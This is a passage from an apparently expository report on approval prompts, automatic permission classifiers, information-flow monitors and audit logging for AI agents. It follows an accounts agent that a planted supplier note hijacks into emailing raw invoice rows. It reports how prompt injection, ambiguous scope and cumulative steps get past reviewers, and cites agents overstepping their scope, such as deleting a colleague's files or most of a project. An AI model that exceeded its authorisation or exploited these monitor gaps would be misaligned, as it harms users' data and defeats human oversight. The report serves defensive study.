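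In the design with a model, the model had removed most of the harmless requests, so seven of the ten prompts were overreach. People still approved 46% of the overreaching requests. Cutting the number of prompts may help a tired reviewer, but these participants had little time to tire and instead had difficulty deciding which requests to refuse.

Even so, people who approved every action refused about 60% of the overreach, against 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. They also let through about 94% of the necessary actions, so they were not simply refusing more of everything. Several differences between the studies probably contributed:

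- Yan's prompts described consequences in plain words, such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass". *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, the least informative form in its comparison.
- Supervising was the participants' whole job. Yan told them to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers were in a coding session that the prompts interrupted.
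- Seven of 18 requests were overreach. In Anthropic's study there was one dangerous command, sometimes after more than 50 ordinary prompts, and people are worse at spotting rare things.
- Before starting, Yan's participants answered eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own. Five of the eight described things the user had not asked for, including reading private messages and buying an optional pass, which may have put participants on their guard.

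The two studies also measured different judgements. A person can refuse a lounge pass because they don't want to pay for it, but refusing a dangerous command requires understanding it. Approval rates in Yan's study varied widely with the action. Among participants asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% let it announce their trip publicly. People seem to protect what they personally care about, and they may not care as much about an employer's invoice file.

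Nobody in either study tried to win the reviewer's trust. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) placed 303 people in nine scenarios where a compromised agent deceived its user. Only 8.6% noticed the attack, and experts were more susceptible in some scenarios. These scenarios are closer to the accounts clerk's position, because a hijacked agent may also write the explanation that accompanies its request. Yan's 60% is probably too optimistic for a clerk facing an attack.

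### Approval habits over months

The closest evidence of how reviewers change over months, which a single session cannot show, comes from code review. In code review, a developer inspects a proposed change, called a pull request, before a project accepts it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The study divided each person's reviews into ten stages of experience. Approval rose from 27.9% of reviews in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

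The rise in approval fits habituation, but Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and so cannot rule out justified trust. The agents received updates during the period, and a reviewer who has seen 50 sound changes has reason to trust the next one. Three findings count against justified trust as the full explanation. Approval tracked a reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar date, whereas steadily improving agents would produce the opposite pattern. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period. The reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most, although someone who trusts an agent for good reason would also write fewer comments.

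Claude Code users change their habits in a similar way. New users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a summary of Anthropic's study of usage data. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks. They may have moved from approving each step to watching the whole job. Watching can catch an agent that strays from its task over half an hour, but it comes too late to stop a single irreversible act, such as emailing the invoice file.

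### When users switch the prompts off

Users who tire of approval prompts can also avoid them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run unprompted. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues noticed that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI also allowed every command beginning with "python".

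In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks, and the rest described weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, users had let actions run without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt lacked the information users needed to decide, and a few reports involved both problems.

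A user of the Cursor coding tool turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. In other reports, the approval prompt was on but useless. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code that file contains.

Where the reports gave the outcome, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable, including 23% with total loss of the affected data. Public reports over-represent disasters, so these figures don't measure how often an unsupervised agent causes damage. Switching prompts off may not have caused all 80 cases, because a tired user might have approved the same commands. The cases do show why approval and recovery need to work together. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them, so one review at the end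 can replace many prompts. It cannot take back a password or an invoice that has left the machine, so it asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

### What an automatic reviewer receives

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes how auto mode decides which actions to review. Tools that only read or search run without review, as do actions that match a user's narrow permission rules. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, since developers can inspect and reverse them with version control. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and connected tools. Auto mode ignores broad permission rules, such as those for Python, because they would let the riskiest commands skip review.

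The classifier works in two stages. First, a language model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model reasons through the same material before giving a final answer. The classifier applies more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or altering shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the particular action. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

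At that time the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Omitting the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and omitting the results keeps out most planted instructions. In the accounts example, such a classifier would receive only the clerk's request to reconcile invoices and a call that sends a file to an unfamiliar address, not the supplier's hidden note. A separate check scans tool results for signs of prompt injection and warns the agent about them.

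The classifier can lack the context it needs to judge an action. If an agent tries to cancel job 4172, for example, the classifier cannot tell whether an earlier search identified that job as the user's. Anthropic has since given it selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Reviewing calls one at a time has another limit, however careful the review. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that several acceptable actions can add up to an outcome the user forbade.

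When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or stops the run if nobody is available to approve. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, even at the user's request, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This avoids the problem of giving a tired reviewer the last word on these actions.

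Codex's agent does most of its work in a sandbox, and Auto-review considers only requests to act outside it. In a sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. After the denials, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and asked the user in three.

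OpenAI's reviewer is itself an agent, and it receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. According to OpenAI, it receives tool results and the visible messages of the agent it reviews, but not that agent's hidden reasoning, and it can make read-only checks. The extra context helps it identify what a command will affect, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a user can override a denial for one retry of the exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can still refuse it. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled the reviewer in some cases, and that it never examines what happens inside the sandbox.

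### Anthropic's published error rates

Anthropic's first figures, from March, look excellent on false alarms and mixed on misses. The classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 from the company's own staff. If the errors were independent, a session with 200 reviewed calls would still have about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block, so it matters that the agent can carry on after a block.

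The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had taken a dangerous step beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The second stage accounts for much of the miss rate. The first stage alone missed 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, where consent is rarely in doubt.

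The classifier had been tested further by August. It missed 11% of the commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had kept some attacks secret for the second round, and the classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples it was shown. These percentages come from different sets of harmful actions and cannot be combined into a trend from 17% to 7%.

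Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the systems flagged more mild cases in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if serious harm were just as common.

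Another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 42 attempts (5.83%) succeeded with Auto-review, and 19.03% succeeded when the model had full access and no reviewer.

This is weak evidence that the auto mode classifier helps. Even with permission checks bypassed, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so a reviewer had almost nothing to stop. Repeating a scenario ten times also gives less information than testing ten new ones, and zero successes in 72 scenarios is statistically consistent with attacks working in up to 4% of similar scenarios. The OpenAI figures are better evidence that a reviewer helps, because the success rate fell by more than two-thirds.

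The attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model and did not adapt to the systems being tested, but an adaptive attack can succeed where fixed ones almost always fail, as in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email experiment. Willison, who has predicted a disaster caused by attacks on coding agents, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Ambiguous requests

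Independent researchers got much worse results when they tested auto mode on a different kind of mistake. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, and clean up files or branches. Each request has a clear goal but leaves open which items the agent may touch or how much risk is acceptable. Across 253 actions that changed something, auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went too far. One reason was that 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project, which never reach the classifier. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

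Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and see no contradiction. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) then worked out the difference in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In November they ran newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same requests. The automatic reviewers approved 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, respectively. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than legitimate ones.

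In one case, the user asks for the deletion of old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the permitted scope, the miss rates on the same recorded actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer legitimate actions.

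The main results for Claude Code show how much depends on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | 0.4%, in separate traffic |
| Ji and colleagues, April: ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, August: dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% | Not reported |
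| Yang and colleagues, November: ambiguous requests | 54% | 37% |
| Yang and colleagues, November: recorded actions, with scope stated | 8% | 2% |

The ambiguous cases are a fair test because, although a reviewer cannot enforce a rule it has never been given, it can refuse an action that the request does not clearly cover. Anthropic's March article gives an agent that picks a likely match for "cancel my job" as an example of what auto mode should block, and AmPermBench contains similar tasks. However, the benchmark deliberately concentrates on ambiguity and every request in it is innocent, so the 54% does not estimate how many hijacked actions would get through.

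Yang and colleagues sent the original requests to stronger models from the same vendors, but misses did not fall for Codex or Qwen Code. They fell for Claude Code only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so many legitimate actions were blocked too. Adding context did not reduce overall misses either when the rules were missing. Once the rules were explicit, adding tool results cut misses from 9% to 2% in a common test across nine models. Claude Code's classifier leaves out tool results to protect against planted text, so it doesn't get this benefit. Yang and colleagues did not test planted text in the reviewer's input.

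An automatic reviewer does not always enforce the rules it is given. In one run, Codex's reviewer correctly gave low authorisation ratings to 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions, then approved 16 of them, usually because the damage seemed limited or reversible. For actions the company has firmly ruled out, a fixed rule in the gate would serve the accounts department better than a reviewer that can weigh the rule against other considerations.

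The agents also improved when they repeated the full tasks with the scope stated, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. A hijacked agent would not follow the scope as reliably, but its reviewer could still check its actions against the stated rule. For the accounts agent, the rule could be that invoices may go only to the supplier they concern, at an address on the company's list.

In practice, someone has to write the scope statement. The scope statements in the experiment came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. When asked to set four simple rules, most of Yan's participants put the decision off by choosing "ask". A company can give the job to someone who knows the work and has time to think before any prompt appears. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its testers performed badly. That advice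 makes sense if the reviewer sees only a few requests, understands the system and knows what the agent was supposed to do, but none of these experiments measured a reviewer in that position.

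## Harm spread over several steps, and what the reviewer needs to see

Suppose the accounts agent also reconciles the supplier invoices each month and reports to the company's external auditor. The finance manager has told it to send only summary totals. Partway through one reconciliation, the agent reads a supplier's note containing a planted instruction and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to email report.csv to the auditor.

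The clerk sees a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name. A clerk who reads every word of the request may still approve it, because the harm comes from an earlier step, when the agent filled the file with rows that the manager had said must not leave. (An attacker gains from this only with access to the auditor's mail, but the company has broken its own rule either way.)

Hossain and colleagues, who give this example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, distinguish two kinds of violation. A local violation, such as an email to a prohibited address, is evident from the proposed call and its arguments. A cumulative violation is evident only when someone relates the call to earlier events or to the files it depends on. Displaying the recipient in large type would help the clerk spot a prohibited address, but not the problem with report.csv.

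Cumulative violations can happen without an attacker. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a calendar task to an agent built on Qwen3-30B, an open model. The user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent made a series of disclosures that were each permitted but together exceeded the limit. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose barely helped, leaving 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that kept a running total prevented all of them and blocked none of the legitimate runs. An agent built on Gemma-4 never exceeded the limit, so how often this happens depends on the model.

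### Following the data from file to file

A running total is enough when the user's limit is a quantity. For report.csv, the gate needs information about where the contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that determines this in four steps.

A recorder outside the agent logs each tool call as it runs, with its actual arguments, the files involved and the effects. The monitor never uses the agent's account of its work, since a hijacked agent could falsely describe report.csv as a table of totals.

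The monitor then updates a graph of how files and other resources relate to each other. Its links mean "derived from", "copied to" or "granted access to". Whenever the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything the agent read to make it. If L(f) stands for the set of sources in the ancestry of file f, the rule is:

L(new file) ⊇ L(input 1) ∪ L(input 2) ∪ … ∪ L(input k)

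The new file's ancestry contains at least every source in the ancestry of its inputs. If the agent reads the invoice table and the supplier's note before it writes report.csv, the calculation is:

L(report.csv) ⊇ {raw invoice rows} ∪ {supplier's note} = {raw invoice rows, supplier's note}

If the agent later converts report.csv to a PDF called "october-summary", the PDF inherits both sources. The rule keeps a source even if the agent may not have copied text from it, so that a sensitive source cannot be lost unnoticed.

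When the agent proposes an action, the monitor predicts its effect. For report.csv, the effect is that the auditor receives a file derived from raw invoice rows. The monitor compares this effect with the user's policy and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when the record is too incomplete to judge the action, so that an action isn't treated as safe just because evidence is missing.

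This approach comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that labels data and restricts where the labelled data may go. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the idea to work by Denning in 1976.

### Why the totals inherit the label too

Under the ancestry rule, even a correct file of totals from the accounts department has raw invoice rows in its ancestry, because the agent calculates the totals from those rows. A policy that kept everything derived from them inside the company would block the email the manager asked for.

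The monitor therefore has to consider both the source of the file's data and how the agent transformed it. In Hossain and colleagues' design, the user's policy specifies which transformations are permitted, so it can allow the agent to add up a column but not to copy its rows. This should work well when the agent uses a tool with a fixed function, such as one that sums a column. If the agent writes its own script, the record may show only that the script read the rows and produced a file.

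Without such exceptions, sensitive labels spread until they restrict much of the agent's harmless work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) studied this "label creep" in a simulation that used no language model. Once a simulated agent received sensitive data, it kept the label and passed it on with anything it sent to other agents. No arrangement eliminated label creep, but dividing the work among more agents reduced the share of tool calls affected, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents. Labels also spread less when agents could communicate directly instead of through intermediaries, though this created more connections to monitor.

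The company could let one agent handle the raw rows and another email the auditor. Under the strict rule, the totals would keep their label when they pass from the first agent to the second. Someone has to authorise removing the label, a step called declassification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that human approval can support declassification. This seems a better use of the finance manager's time than approving individual emails, since a single decision to let the auditor receive column totals can cover every month's report.

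### How well the monitor worked

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on tasks involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. They prepared 120 points at which the next action would violate the user's policy and 120 matching points at which it would not. The monitor flagged 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 38 of 40 local violations and 69 of 80 cumulative ones. It raised five false alerts on the legitimate actions and returned "unknown" for two.

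The monitor was also used as a gate that blocked both violations and unknowns without asking anyone. For an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the share of attack runs in which an unauthorised action went ahead fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. For an agent built on a second small model, it fell from 48.3% to 5.8%. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Checks took a median of 24 milliseconds and needed no extra language model calls.

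Further tests on the Llama agent removed parts of the monitor or made its job harder:

| Monitor | Cumulative violations caught, of 80 | False alerts, of 120 | Attack runs with an unauthorised action, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 5 | 6 |
| Without ancestry links | 48 | 6 | 18 |
| Without the accumulated record of earlier steps | 16 | 3 | 31 |
| Without the user's policy | 30 | 15 | 27 |
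| Complete, against attacks designed to evade it | 60 | 5 | 12 |
| Complete, with gaps in the event record | 51 | 8 | 8 |

The user's policy was as important to the monitor as the history. Without the policy, the monitor could only give general warnings about sensitive actions, so it missed most cumulative violations and raised three times as many false alerts.

Gaps in the record did not let many more attacks through, because the gate blocked whatever it could not judge. However, completion of legitimate work fell from 83.3% with a complete record to 76.7%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending "unknown" cases to a person, along with a statement of what is missing. A company whose tools keep poor logs would then send its reviewers many cases that they cannot settle either.

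The results are encouraging, but the test was small. The 120 violations were variations on 24 attack scripts, and the attacks designed to evade the monitor were fixed in advance, so no attacker adapted to the monitor's responses. Half the test points were violations, whereas a real accounts department would have very few.

### When the effect is hidden in a program

The monitor can predict an email's effect from the recipient and the attachment. Predicting the effect of a shell command such as "python3 setup.py" is harder because it depends on the code the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another, where the build instructions differ.

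Their system, Caper, runs the command before anyone approves it. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, executes the command with the network disabled, and gives a language model a short report of what happened, including changed files, reads of secrets and attempted connections. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

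On 102 tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in at least 14.8% with the other systems.

Like a staging area for files, this works only for effects the system can undo. A reviewer could inspect report.csv in a trial workspace, but the system can't take back an email once it has sent it to the auditor.

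### What the record of one run cannot reveal

Some violations leave no evidence in any single run, even when the record is complete. Pandey and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant that may tell coworkers when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. One day the user has an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers ten o'clock. On another day the same slots are free, but the meeting is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers eleven. Both offers are truthful and permitted. But if the assistant's choice depends on the reason for the meeting, the pattern of offers reveals something about that reason.

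The policy here requires any two runs with the same request and the same permitted information to disclose the same thing. A single run cannot break this rule, because there is nothing to compare it with. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will therefore detect none of these violations, whatever model it uses.

They also showed the two scheduling runs to nine language models. When judging one action at a time, eight never blocked anything in 30 trials, and the ninth blocked an action in three. When shown both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time, and the other flagged it in 17 of 30 trials.

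This problem may be rare. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 runs of a scheduling test. Where the problem matters, an organisation can compare runs in an audit or accept false alarms. It can also prevent the leak by withholding the information. If the program that writes the offer receives only a list of free slots, its choice cannot depend on the reason for a meeting. Likewise, an agent that receives only the totals cannot put raw rows in report.csv.

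### Four versions of the approval screen

The monitor's record can also help a person decide. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers review an agent's requests, with 20 people using each of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, for 960 in total, and half of the requests violated the user's stated policy.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact arguments of the call. The log screen also showed the user's original instruction and every earlier event in chronological order. The last screen, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. In the invoice case, it quoted the manager's restriction, listed the exact transfer, and stated above the buttons that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and would go to the approved auditor. Reviewers could open the events behind that statement. The ledger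 didn't indicate whether the action was a violation, because that would have given reviewers a fact missing from the log.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
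| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points between the short description and the full log, and by another 8.3 points with the ledger. After adjustment for differences between participants and scenarios, unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The ledger may help considerably, but the study was too small to rule out that it makes no difference.

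Its users decided about five seconds faster than users of the log, but they took twice as long as people with the short description and approved fewer legitimate requests. For a company, the extra safety therefore means slower decisions and delayed work.

The ledger did not help when a violation depended on several earlier steps. Ledger users and log users each approved 7 of 30 such requests. A single sentence may compress a long chain too much, and Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation instead. The result rests on only 30 decisions per screen, so it is a reason to test those designs but not a firm finding about the ledger.

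These volunteers made only 12 decisions each, and on average half of the requests they saw contained a violation. A clerk who sees one violation in a thousand requests will probably be less alert, given how approval fatigue affects people who use coding agents. The better screens may lose some of their advantage if people stop reading them.

Making fewer requests can also make them easier to judge. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes combining related operations into one clearly scoped request. The manager could approve the whole job of sending October's totals to the auditor, and the agent would need to ask again only if it went outside that scope. The monitor itself should store the scope, so that it survives compaction and handovers to other agents.

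### Clearer summaries and misplaced confidence

A reviewer who relies on a summary can also become more confident in a wrong decision. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge whether a web agent had answered questions correctly. For half the questions, participants saw the agent's ordinary record of steps and screenshots. For the rest, the screen also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

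Accuracy barely changed, from 35 of 48 answers correct with the ordinary record to 37 of 48 with the new screen. People who correctly identified an error did so faster with the new screen, in about 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But people who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The study was small and these estimates are rough.

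The new screen put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record listed as complete, even when the record was wrong. The Cumulative Consent Ledger avoids this mistake by using an independent record, but its monitor can make others. Hossain and colleagues did not test what happens when the ledger's statement is wrong, and they call for a study of this.

Reviewers with access to evidence also need to know which evidence to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained a hidden defect. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

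*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends grouping an agent's actions by goal instead of listing them chronologically. Better organisation may also help automatic reviewers. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) arranged the records of coding work into linked groups of evidence and gave them to eight language models. In most settings, this helped the models identify decisions that a user should check and find the evidence for them, but they still missed many such decisions.

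### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

A user who watches an agent work, as in Operator's watch mode, sees every step but has to notice the important one. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 22 people and 16 websites, each containing one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked consent box or a false claim that stock was running out. Each participant did eight tasks alone and oversaw OpenAI's Operator on the other eight by watching a recording, which they could pause or reject.

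People avoided the manipulation more often when overseeing the agent on ten of the websites, equally often on four and less often on two. Much of the credit may belong to Operator. In an earlier test without an overseer, it had avoided the manipulation on 11 websites and stopped to ask the user on the other five. The results for those five give a better idea of what the overseers contributed:

| Manipulative design | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when overseeing |
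|---|---|---|
| Harmful default setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded consent | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only seemed compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20.0% | 33.3% |

Each percentage is based on only 10 to 12 people. Even so, overseers often let the agent continue at the points where it had previously stopped for a decision. When they avoided a manipulation, they often did so by ending the task after the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They didn't need to recognise the trick to do this.

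Overseeing the agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw, compared with 59% of those they did themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and the live page, which often made them miss actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

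Watching a recording is less engaging than watching an agent spend one's own money. But the accounts clerk probably has the same attention problem, because a request to send report.csv draws attention to the email and away from how the agent made the attachment. Tang and colleagues recommend that a confirmation request show what the agent inspected and which options it considered. For report.csv, the clerk would also need to see the step that copied the raw rows.

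## What agent logs record and how they reach the SIEM

Suppose the clerk approves the email carrying the invoice file, and three days later a supplier asks how a stranger knows its prices. The company then has to find out what the agent sent, why, and whether it has done the same before. The mail server's log shows a message from the agent's mailbox and little else, so the company must rely on what the harness recorded for the rest.

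### A record of one email

A harness could write the following record when the email tool finishes. All the values are fictional.

| Field | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time and sequence number | 14 October 2026, 09:41:09 UTC; event 212 | When did this happen, and is an earlier event missing? |
| Session | s-8841 | Which other steps belong to the same job? |
| Agent and version | accounts-agent, 3.2 | Which software ran, and had it just changed? |
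| Acting for | H. Lang, finance manager | Whose request was the agent carrying out? |
| Model | The exact model name and release | Are other agents on this model at risk? |
| Tool and call number | send_email, call 7f3a | What kind of action was it? |
| Arguments | One recipient outside the supplier list; october-invoices.csv, with the file's hash | What left the company, and where did it go? |
| Result | Mail server accepted it; message ID 5521 | Did the action succeed? |
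| Data sources | Supplier document 0932; the invoice folder | What had the agent read that could have redirected it? |
| Approval | Rule 4 asked; D. Moreau allowed it at 09:40:52 | Did the call reach the gate, and who let it through? |
| Credential | Mailbox token 18 | What should the company revoke? |

The data sources probably save the investigator the most time, because they lead to document 0932 and its white text, and a search for that number finds every other session that read the document. The hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents, so it still identifies the invoice file if the agent renames it. The approval field shows whether the gate missed the call or the clerk approved it, and these two failures need different fixes.

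The harness has to fill in these fields from the call it ran, not from the agent's account of it. Under the cyber agencies' joint guidance, logs should also include prompts and memory use, which help when a planted instruction arrived in an earlier session.

### How OpenTelemetry describes an agent's work

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives programs a common way to report what they are doing. Its semantic conventions are agreed names for the fields in those reports. Without them, one agent's log might have a field called "tool" and another's "function_name", and the security team would need a separate rule for each.

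The basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and a reference to the operation that contains it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span called invoke_agent, which covers a run of the agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines spans for calls to the model, usually named "chat", and a span called execute_tool for each tool call. Nested together, they form a trace. For the accounts agent it might look like this:

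```
invoke_agent accounts-agent
    chat
    execute_tool read_document
    chat
    execute_tool read_invoices
    chat
    execute_tool send_email
    chat
```

The outer span can include the agent's ID, name and version, a data source ID, and a conversation ID that links traces from the same session. An execute_tool span can include the tool's name, type and description, and the call number.

Tools often run on another company's server, where a trace could break off. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes separate conventions for the Model Context Protocol that pass the trace's identity along with the call, so the server's spans can join the same tree. This works only if the software at both ends emits spans that follow these conventions. When one agent calls another, Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises the calling agent to emit the invoke_agent span and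 the called agent to record its own work under its own name. If the called agent uses the caller's name instead, an investigator cannot tell which of the two took an action, such as sending an email.

By default, these spans leave out most of what the investigator needs. The conventions make a tool's arguments and results optional, along with the messages to and from the model. A default trace of the attack would show that accounts-agent ran send_email at 09:41 without an error, and the traces of that week's legitimate emails would show the same thing apart from the time.

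This default makes sense because the content is often large and may be confidential. OpenTelemetry gives developers three choices: record no content, put the content on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. It suggests putting content on the spans mainly in settings such as pre-production testing, where volume is manageable and privacy rules allow it. For production systems with a lot of data or sensitive data, it recommends separate storage, which can have its own access controls. A security analyst could then see that a session sent an attachment, but only an investigator with a reason could open the email.

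Sampling causes another gap. Companies that use traces to study performance often keep only a fraction of them, which is enough to find a slow database but can miss a single stolen file. OpenTelemetry recommends that a program that uploads content to separate storage run even when the system drops the span, but a company that samples its agent traces should still exempt tool calls that change something or send data out from sampling.

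### Field names that still change

The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to OpenTelemetry's AI conventions in each of the five versions from 1.37 to 1.41. One change replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", and another added the conventions for the Model Context Protocol. In May 2026 OpenTelemetry still labelled the AI conventions "Development", with no public date for a stable version.

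The OpenTelemetry definitions moved to their own repository in June. As of 21 August, according to Wang, that repository had no official release and was still labelled "Development". The main repository now marks its old definitions as deprecated, but only because they have moved.

A detection rule can stop working without producing an error. If the agent no longer emits a field that the rule looks for, the rule finds nothing, and the dashboard looks the same as it would if there had been nothing to detect. OpenTelemetry tells existing software to keep emitting its old version of the conventions until someone opts in to the new one. This avoids sudden breakage, but two agents in one company may then use different names for the same thing. A security team can guard against both problems by sending a harmless test event through each rule after every update.

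### No field for the person who authorised the agent

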